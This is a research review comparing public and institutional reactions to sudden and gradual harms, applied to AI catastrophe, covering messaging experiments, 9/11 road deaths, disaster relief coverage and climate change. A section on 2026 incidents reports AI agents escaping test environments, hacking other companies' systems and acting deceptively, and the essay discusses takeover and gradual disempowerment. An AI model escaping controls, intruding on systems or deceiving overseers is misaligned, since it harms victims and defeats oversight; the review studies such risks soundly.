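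Some research, quoted in ArtsJournal, finds that people "demand less evidence to diagnose lasting decline than lasting improvement". The researchers report this pattern across many methods and contexts. For example, a few bad results might convince someone that a team is in decline, while the same number of good results would not convince them that it had recovered. This runs counter to the story of the boiling frog, which suggests that people are slow to recognise that things are getting worse.

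This is compatible with the idea that slow declines escape notice, because people could need less evidence for a decline than for an improvement and still need a lot. They also have to see the evidence. In the jar example, Carla never compares the latest estimate with the first, so she has no evidence of a trend to weigh, however little she would need.

*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports that people judge whether something is good or bad sooner than they expect to. If that holds for slow declines, someone who says she would want ten years of data before calling something a decline might decide after three.

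Once people have noticed a change, how large it seems can depend on whether it crosses a boundary. In experiments with a total of 2,880 participants, *Perceiving attitude change* found that a shift in someone's opinion from negative to positive seemed larger than an equal shift from negative to less negative. This resembles the lake result, where every winter fell on one side of a boundary or the other, but it is clearer evidence about how people judge change, because participants were asked how large a known change seemed.

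### Predictions for slow AI catastrophes

The predictions that follow are inferences from lakes, jars and opinions to much larger losses.

The lake experiments suggest that people would find gradual disempowerment more serious if they saw it as a yes-or-no record of whether a boundary had been crossed. A graph in which wages fall slowly from 60% to 40% of national income might cause little alarm. A yearly record of whether wages made up at least half of national income might cause more, although it contains less information. But a yes-or-no record can be falsely reassuring. In Kulveit and colleagues' relative version of disempowerment, elections continue but decide little, so a record of whether an election took place would show no change.

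Gradual harm may feel sudden to the people it affects. Even when an economy loses jobs over twenty years, each worker loses hers on a particular day. Diffuse economic harm and the absolute version of disempowerment would involve millions of these abrupt losses, so they might alarm people more than you would expect from the smooth national averages. The relative version would involve fewer of them.

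Moving reference points would matter most for changes that take decades. People who enter a profession after AI has taken over half of its decisions would regard that as normal, like Carla in the jar example, and those who remember the earlier arrangement, like Ann, would eventually retire. If the jar results were sound, they would suggest that officials who supervise AI systems would more readily approve an expansion of the systems' authority in ten small steps than in one large one. Because the replication failed, this is only a hypothesis.

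Epistemic erosion could also damage the abilities people would need to detect it. A doctor who has always relied on AI for difficult diagnoses can't easily tell how much worse she is without it. A yearly pass-or-fail test without AI would provide a fixed point of comparison, and people would notice when a doctor went from passing to failing. But the research on decline suggests that people may also be too quick to conclude that public knowledge is deteriorating. Some of those alarms would be false, which might make a real decline harder to distinguish from the usual complaints.

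These predictions are all about people living through a catastrophe, not people reading about one in a survey. If the survey describes how gradual disempowerment ends, the reader doesn't have to notice the change herself, and she compares the outcome with her life today because her reference point has had no time to move. Neither mechanism gives her a reason to judge a gradual catastrophe milder than a sudden one with the same losses, so if she does, something else must explain it. A reader who judges the two equally bad might still fail to react to the gradual one while living through it.

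## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have also run experiments in which people read headlines, articles or stories about AI and then rate the risks. None of these experiments compared a sudden AI catastrophe with a gradual one. They do test a simpler idea, common in arguments about AI, that dramatic talk of extinction draws attention away from more ordinary harms.

### Catastrophic headlines and present harms

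*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the tone constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

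Participants then answered up to three kinds of question about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. The "likelihood" question asked about likelihood over the next ten years, and the "impact" question asked how significant an outcome would be if it occurred. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the answers. The last column gives *P*-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested.

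| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
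| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The third experiment found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted *P*-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but compatible with one of 0.1.

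Participants rated immediate risks higher than existential risks on both capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three questions asked about worry. Existential and immediate risks got about the same ratings on impact, the question closest to perceived severity. Participants gave AI's benefits similar ratings too, so "significant" evidently didn't mean "bad" to them, and the impact ratings don't show that they thought a catastrophe for humanity would be no worse than biased decisions or misinformation. The study therefore shows that present harms seemed more likely to participants, but it provides little evidence about which harms people consider worse.

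Ratings are also a weak test of distraction because a person can raise her rating for extinction without lowering her rating for bias. A legislature has limited time, so a week spent on extinction leaves a week less for bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open whether talk of future catastrophe affects funding and the attention of regulators.

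### Fearful, hopeful and vivid messages

If dread drives reactions to AI, a frightening account of a catastrophe should affect people more than a calm account of the same one. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested something close to this with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse it or people lose control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

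The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it 1. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

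The dissertation is unpublished, and Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other property of an article could explain its effect. A more basic problem is that the hopeful article describes promising safety work, which is a good reason to think a catastrophe less likely. Its readers may have rated the risk lower because of those facts rather than the article's tone.

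In another experiment, an honours thesis project, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the other half described the scale of the problem with statistics. Every story increased concern about AI risks, but the stories about one victim increased it slightly more, with a difference of 0.06 points (standard error 0.03).

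Readers rated the stories about one victim as more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed 0.04 of the 0.06 points to vividness and almost none to perceived control over the risk. The researchers did not design the stories to vary perceived control, so it may still matter. They also did not vary vividness directly, so people who were already more concerned may have found the stories more vivid. These results come from a forum post, not a peer-reviewed article.

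The most compelling story featured a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only one about a hypothetical future event, so a danger does not have to already exist to be compelling. An abrupt takeover might be easier to write about vividly than gradual disempowerment, but that depends on how each is presented. A story about a slow catastrophe can follow an identifiable victim, such as a bookkeeper whose clients leave one by one, while a single sentence about human extinction describes no particular person or scene.

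### The case for concrete messages

Some campaigners think that talk of extinction doesn't work on the public at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it fails because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. On the second point, they suggest that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to readers who have no intuition for how quickly AI could improve itself. They recommend starting with jobs, children and relationships, in the hope that rules against everyday harms, such as requiring safety testing before release, will also reduce catastrophic risks.

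The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and wrote the preprint to help mobilise the public. They do not dismiss extinction, and they want policies that would prevent it. Because they want to find messages that work, they have good reason to test messages carefully, but also a reason to prefer a clear recommendation to an uncertain one.

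Their main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The survey was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

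This method is good at ranking messages but can't show that any of them fails. If each of the six themes would persuade between 10% and 15% of people to sign a petition, one of them would still come last. The survey also relied on people's predictions of what would move them, and it had no control group that saw no message.

The ranking doesn't follow speed, either. Job losses and inequality are both slow and spread over many people, so they should have ranked close together if speed drove the results, but job losses were at the top and inequality was near the bottom. Weapons of mass destruction, which can kill many people at once, ranked above inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation, that people respond to what feels tangible and close to them, fits the ranking better.

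### Testing the claim against the experiments

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the three psychological barriers apply to AI. If people dismissed reminders of death to defend themselves, catastrophic messages should leave their beliefs unchanged or make them more sceptical. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and in Johanna's, such messages instead raised people's ratings of the risk.

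Two preprints from 2026 support the same conclusion, although neither is strong evidence. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had shifted than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37.

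The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although that is the belief a text about AI catastrophe seems most likely to change. The questions about control and testing differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of the apparent shift in confidence. The question about society stayed the same, so that result is more reliable.

The other preprint, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* by Kestin and Soares (2026), concerns a talk at Harvard based on Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation with him afterwards. The 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event raised their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little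 about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

Trippenbach and colleagues use that book's title as an example of a message most people would dismiss. These newcomers did not dismiss it, but they had chosen to attend the talk, and no control group heard a different talk. The speaker was also one of the two researchers and runs an institute that campaigns on the danger.

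These studies contradict the claim that people can't take in messages about extinction, but not the claim that such messages fail to mobilise people. A person can raise her estimate of the risk and never think about it again. Every study measured opinions soon after the message, so a defensive reaction could have come later. The closest thing to evidence about action is in Johanna's dissertation, where readers of the fearful and hopeful articles had slightly stronger intentions to look for more information and talk about the risks. However, people often don't act on their intentions.

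Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that catastrophic risks seem abstract partly because people know of no precedent. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason for concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

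For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible. The sessions were qualitative, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the size of the incident's effect is unknown. Still, the result suggests that a real event can make an AI takeover seem concrete without making it seem slower or less deadly.

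The focus groups also support part of Trippenbach and colleagues' advice. Participants backed specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and Engagious recommends starting with current problems. But the claim that AI is "making people dumber", which describes a gradual harm, was not very compelling because users didn't think it was happening to them, although many participants worried about children. This is consistent with epistemic erosion being hard to notice in oneself.

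### Does sudden catastrophe dominate attention?

The experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the dread hypothesis, that a sudden AI catastrophe dominates people's attention because it is the most dreadful prospect. People consider present harms more likely than existential ones, they prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction, and headlines about catastrophe don't reliably reduce their concern about anything else. In polls, people also rank AI below many everyday problems.

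People may still find a sudden catastrophe more alarming than a gradual one that is equally likely and equally harmful. Suppose a woman thinks mass unemployment is twenty times as likely as an AI takeover. She might triple the weight she gives the takeover because it would be sudden, and triple it again because more people would die. Nine times the weight doesn't make up for a twentyfold difference in likelihood, so she would still worry more about unemployment. Her overall concern wouldn't reveal the effect of suddenness.

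The messages in these experiments describe harms that differ in far more than speed. Extinction seems unlikely to most people, lies in the future, is familiar mainly from films and would affect everyone. Biased decisions and misinformation already occur, many people have encountered them, and each case affects only some people. Messages about catastrophe also may not describe something sudden. Kestin and Soares, for example, asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment without saying how quickly either would happen.

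Present harms are also a poor substitute for a gradual catastrophe. A headline about a biased hiring program describes a problem that may stay the same size for decades. No experiment described here tested a message about gradual disempowerment. Most readers would find that outcome as remote and speculative as a takeover, so the message might do as badly as one about extinction, or worse.

### An experiment that varies only the path

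Researchers can't isolate the effect of suddenness just by describing one catastrophe as sudden and another as gradual. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain why in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. When a survey calls an imaginary country "a democracy", people also become more likely to assume that it is in Europe. If they oppose attacking it, the reason might be its location rather than its form of government. Similarly, people who read that AI seizes power in a week may assume that the AI is more capable, that more people die or that it happens sooner. Any of these assumptions could make the sudden version seem worse.

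Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating the background details helped, but only with those details and closely related ones. Building a chance event into the story to determine which version happens tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs, though it can create other problems.

For AI, the basic design would use two stories with the same end state, probability and date. Both could end in 2060 with AI systems in charge of the economy, governments and armies, and people living comfortably but unable to regain control. The stated chance of this would be 5% in both stories, after allowing for everything people might do to prevent it. In the sudden story, people keep full control until 2060, then lose it within a single week. In the gradual story, they lose it in equal steps from 2030 to 2060.

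The losses differ even when both stories end on the same date. In the gradual story, people lose an average of half their control over the 30 years, which is equivalent to 15 years with no control. If participants still consider the sudden story worse, this extra loss can't be the reason. A third story, in which people lose all control in one week in 2045, would match the gradual story's total loss by 2060.

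To keep readers from assuming that the sudden AI is more powerful, the researcher could let chance decide the speed of the takeover. For example, all AI systems could share a fault that transfers control to them, with a random choice of factory settings deciding whether it takes effect everywhere in one week or step by step over 30 years. This would make the comparison cleaner, but the gradual story would be less like Kulveit and colleagues' version, in which competition drives people out.

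After reading, participants should say how advanced they think AI was in 2029. Neither the sudden nor the gradual catastrophe has begun by then, so its speed can't affect the answer. If the groups give different answers, they have pictured different worlds, and the comparison between them is unreliable. Participants should also give their own estimate of the probability, since many will not accept 5% just because a story states it.

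Participants would rate separately how bad the outcome is and how much it worries them. Some should read one story, either sudden or gradual, and others should read both, because people can judge a story differently when they see it alongside another. Each path needs several stories, so that the result doesn't depend on how one of them is written. About 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times that many per version in their last experiment, if its four groups were equal in size.

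Stories in which nobody dies are easier to match, but they leave out much of what people dread. In a second pair of stories, the same number of people would die either over 20 years or on a single day halfway through that period. This would keep the years of life lost about equal and show whether speed matters only when a catastrophe kills people.

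## How people and institutions reacted to sudden and slow harms

Such an experiment would show how people rate stories, which may not predict well what they do when their own money or safety is at stake. Records of past behaviour are more realistic, but researchers can't control what else changes when a disaster strikes. Even when the records show a strong reaction, they may not reveal which feature of the event caused it.

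### Driving after 11 September 2001

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he argued that fear of such an event led to the deaths of about 1,600 Americans on the roads in the year after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

Gigerenzer's argument has three steps. First, Americans flew less. Air passengers travelled 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December. Second, some people who avoided flying drove instead. Nobody records why people drive, so he looked for a rise in total traffic. He expected the largest rise on rural interstate highways because they carry much of the long-distance driving. The table shows how miles driven changed from the year before.

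| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Third, more people died. Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He added nine crashes to each average because 2001 had been slightly worse than usual before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the next 12 months, by a total of 317 in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, these 1,505 extra crashes amount to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths he counts on the four hijacked planes.

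The timing only partly fits this explanation. The surplus of fatal crashes averaged 106 a month in late 2001, when traffic on rural interstates rose most, and 132 a month afterwards. From April 2002, traffic grew more slowly on rural interstates than on the roads as a whole. Gigerenzer concludes that traffic returned to normal after a year, but in his figures only its growth slowed. Traffic grew by almost 3% in that year and by 0.5% afterwards, which left it about 1.6% above the level that steady growth of 0.9% would have produced. Fatal crashes returned to the baseline while traffic was still above that level, so extra driving can't fully explain the surplus.

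Other researchers disagree about both the number of deaths and their cause. Gigerenzer's first study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), estimated 353 extra deaths for October to December 2001 alone. In *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying* (2004), Sivak and Flannagan estimated 1,018 by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from trends earlier in 2000 and 2001. They still doubted that people had simply driven where they would otherwise have flown. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reported that 45% of the increase occurred on local roads and that pedestrians and cyclists accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

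*Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) reanalysed the three months of data from Gigerenzer's first study and found no significant national increase in miles driven or traffic deaths. But traffic deaths rose in the Northeast, as did fatal accidents in which police cited a driver for alcohol or drugs. The paper suggests that people who lived near the attacks drove worse because of stress. Three months of data make for a weak test, so the result doesn't rule out a national increase.

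*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a comment on the first study, raises the more general problem of inferring what individuals did from totals, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. If a distracted driver kills a cyclist on the way to work, the death adds to the surplus of road deaths even if neither had considered flying. To show that people died because they avoided planes, a researcher would have to look at individual deaths.

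Newer evidence suggests that shocking news can cause road deaths without changing how people travel. *Traffic Accidents Increase the Day After a Mass Shooting* (Brace, 2026) describes a study of the ten deadliest American mass shootings between 2008 and 2023, excluding those on public holidays. Traffic deaths rose by 14.3% the following day but did not rise after shootings in which nobody died. The researchers suspect stress, though they can't rule out that the news distracted drivers. Few people would cancel a flight because of a mass shooting, so the rise probably wasn't caused by people driving instead of flying. It is less clear that stress or distraction could keep road deaths high for a whole year.

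People in Spain reacted differently after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that Spaniards avoided trains but did not suffer extra road deaths. Gigerenzer adds that highway traffic fell, and suggests that Spaniards had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism. There is good evidence from both countries that people avoid a form of transport after an attack on it, but the evidence that this avoidance kills people is weaker and comes only from the United States.

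People who drove across the country after the attacks because they thought it was safer than flying were very probably mistaken. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as a nonstop flight. By that estimate, driving the 3,000 miles from Boston to Los Angeles is about 250 times as dangerous as flying there nonstop. Even if the attacks had made flying 100 times as dangerous as before, the plane would still have been safer. Some people, though, may have driven to avoid hours of fear on a plane or the new security checks.

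None of this shows that people reacted because the deaths were sudden. Gigerenzer contrasts the attacks with preventable medical errors, which killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people avoided hospitals as a result. But avoiding hospitals meant going without treatment, whereas people who avoided planes could often drive. People may also have reacted to the attacks because they were deliberate and the people behind them might strike again.

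### News coverage and disaster relief

Governments can respond unevenly to disasters too, and news coverage is one reason. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) describes two storms in India. One killed 250 people when there was little other news. American television networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid. The other, about a year later in May 1999, killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover it, and its victims received no American relief.

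Serious disasters attract both journalists and aid, so a simple comparison can't show whether coverage itself affects aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two factors that change how much coverage a disaster gets but have no connection with how badly its victims need help. One was the dates of the Olympic Games. The other was how crowded the news was, measured by the minutes evening broadcasts spent on their first three items. On the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, those items took up an average of 16 and a half minutes.

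The data cover 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. When the first three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by about 4 percentage points, and the chance of relief fell by about 3. If other news affects relief only by crowding out reports of disasters, then about three of every four disasters that lose coverage also lose relief, so coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The full calculation gives 68 or 82 points, depending on the control variables, with a standard error of about 25.

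This large effect applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet news day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive aid regardless of coverage, and many small disasters had no chance of receiving any. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average.

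They also estimated how many people have to die in different kinds of disaster for the networks to be equally likely to cover them. The third column compares each kind with a volcanic eruption that affects the same number of people in the same country, year and month.

| Disaster | Share in the news | Deaths needed per volcano death | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
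| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The last ratio follows from two estimates. With the same number of deaths, a volcano is 64 percentage points more likely than a food shortage to make the news. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the death toll raises the chance of coverage by about 6.05 percentage points. For a food shortage to match a volcano's chance of coverage, the logarithm of its death toll must be higher by 64/6.05, or about 10.6, which means roughly 40,000 times as many deaths (*e* to the power of 10.6). The paper's introduction rounds the ratio to 40,000 but attributes it to droughts, for which the ratio is 2,395.

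The calculation ends with an exponential, so small errors in the gap produce large errors in the ratio. The standard error for food shortages is about 10 points. A gap of 54 points would give a ratio of about 7,500, and a gap of 74 points would give about 205,000. The data include only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered 3% of them, which is probably just one. The average volcano in the data killed 853 people, so the estimated ratio, which should not be taken literally, implies that a food shortage would have to kill 33 million to get the same attention.

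Eisensee and Strömberg counted only news stories from two days before a disaster to 40 days after it. That window suits an earthquake, but a drought has no obvious first day, and journalists may not report on it until months later. Some slow disasters that look neglected in the data may have received their coverage outside the window. The comparison between kinds of disaster is therefore much weaker evidence than the Olympic comparison, which concerns the effect of coverage on relief.

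Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign media favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Many floods are sudden, so suddenness can't be the only reason for the difference. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency USAID, said that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on", which may be a better explanation.

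Droughts received American relief slightly more often than volcanoes did, although television networks covered volcanoes far more often. Droughts also affected far more people, an average of 5.7 million each, compared with 39,000 for volcanoes. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the number of people affected influenced relief about as much as the number killed did, but influenced coverage much less. An aid agency with a duty to assess need may therefore notice a slow disaster that television viewers never hear about.

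### AI incidents and AI trends in 2026

In 2026, AI companies faced both abrupt incidents and slower changes. The most prominent incident happened in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

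OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks. The slower changes drew other kinds of response.

| Change | When it happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents develop the behaviour behind the breach | From May | OpenAI overlooks or fails to act on several warning signs |
| The agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI discloses its role on 21 July and announces a two-week pause in some training on 18 August |
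| Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comes to write over 80% of the company's merged code | By May, from a few per cent before February 2025 | Anthropic calls in June for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide |
| The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rises from under 1% to 26% | February to August | Anthropic's chief executive calls on 12 September for a slower pace, and the company commits to admitting outside evaluators |
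| Young workers in jobs exposed to AI fall behind their peers in employment | A gap of 19% in an August estimate | By October, a New York State commission is examining AI's effects on the workforce |

The pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), applied to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. In September 2026, Anthropic published the figures on Claude's research, in which "leads" means that Claude directs the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026). WXXI News reported on the New York commission in October.

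The history of the Hugging Face breach supports the view that institutions act on sudden harms and only talk about slow ones. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the relevant behaviour to more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The pause came only after the breach, although the danger was already present in June.

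Anthropic also took stronger action after incidents than in response to a trend. In June, it called for a worldwide option to pause but did not stop its own research. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Comparing two responses by the same company at least rules out differences in caution between companies as an explanation.

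But the breaches differed from the slow trends in more than speed. For example, they left detailed evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's 37-page technical report on its incident and a 91-page outside analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. A warning sign in June could have meant several things, but the breach showed that the models could attack another company. A manager who cared only about evidence would therefore also have become more cautious in July.

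The breach also had an identifiable culprit. As a victim, Hugging Face had good reason to find out who had attacked it, and it disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. No single company caused the employment gap. Thousands of employers each hired a few fewer people, and a weak job market or a change in what young people study could explain part of the gap. The title of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, which is unlikely to prompt emergency measures.

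OpenAI could also respond to the breach in an obvious way, by stopping the tests, fixing the controls and delaying training until they were fixed. By contrast, if one company stops automating its own research, its competitors carry on and the industry-wide trend hardly changes. The company would also lose the benefits of automation. Anthropic benefits when Claude does more of its research, but OpenAI gained nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

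Even the link between the breach and the pause is less certain than their timing suggests, because OpenAI had at least one other reason to be careful that month. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity risk from Astra, a then-unreleased model, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

The slow trend in automated research also drew a serious response before any of these breaches became public. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes Anthropic's call in June for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* relied on measurements, and no disaster prompted the call. For example, AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months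 later they had reached the top of the benchmark for this task. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sketches three futures and considers it unlikely that progress will stall.

A slow change can therefore attract attention if somebody measures it and has a reason to extrapolate. But Anthropic gave up much less by making its call than it would have by pausing. Calls made later in the year are harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", but by then he had also seen that summer's breaches.

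Automated research isn't a very good example of a slow change either. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is gradual only in that no single day stands out. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might take decades, which would give people far more time to get used to it.

Eisensee and Strömberg's method could separate at least one of these explanations from the rest. If publicity drives the response, we would expect AI companies and governments to do less about an incident that becomes public during the Olympics than about a similar one in a week with little other news. Testing this would require many comparable incidents, and so far there have been only a few.

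## Climate change as a precedent for slow catastrophe

There are decades of evidence on how people respond to global warming, but only a few months of evidence on how AI companies react to slow trends. Scientists were warning governments about warming by the 1980s, and global emissions have risen in most years since. One popular explanation is that warming is too slow to frighten anyone. If so, people would probably neglect a gradual AI catastrophe for the same reason. But if the main obstacles are cost, free-riding and lobbying, people might have neglected a faster catastrophe too.

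### Why warming might fail to alarm people

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) starts from the claim that worry leads people to take precautions. She argues that neither experience of global warming nor descriptions of it worry people much.

People who learn from experience give recent events the most weight, and a rare event has usually not happened recently. Weber and two colleagues had people choose between two decks of cards. One deck always paid $9, while the other paid $10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Of the people who saw the odds in a pie chart, 72% chose the certain $9, compared with 24% of those who learned the odds by drawing cards. Someone who judges warming by the local weather is in a similar position to the people drawing cards, since most years bring no disaster.

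People who rely on descriptions instead may not dread gradual warming. A steady change in average temperatures seems familiar and controllable, because people in Miami could in principle move to Vancouver. Weber thinks only rapid, catastrophic change or worldwide hardship for future generations could cause visceral fear. She therefore expects people to rate gradual warming low on both dread and unknown risk, although they usually rate delayed hazards as less well known. Gradual disempowerment might likewise seem familiar to people who think of it as ordinary automation.

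In a Los Angeles Times essay, which he reposted on his Random House blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that the brain evolved to respond to threats with four features that global warming lacks. Nobody intends global warming, it doesn't offend people's moral sense, it threatens the future rather than the present, and it happens too slowly to notice. His example of slow change is Los Angeles traffic, which grew enormously over several decades while residents only grumbled. He thinks they would have revolted if it had grown that much in a day.

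Only the last of Gilbert's four features is about the speed of change. His comparison of anthrax with influenza, which kills far more people but worries them less, is about intention. Neither he nor Weber tested what happens when speed alone varies. In a letter in the Los Angeles Times' *We are the villain* (2006), a reader pointed out that Europeans paid more than twice as much for petrol as Americans and drove less. Europe has long taxed fuel for reasons unrelated to the climate, but the objection is fair. Warming is equally slow for everyone, so slowness can't explain why some countries do more about it than others.

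### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

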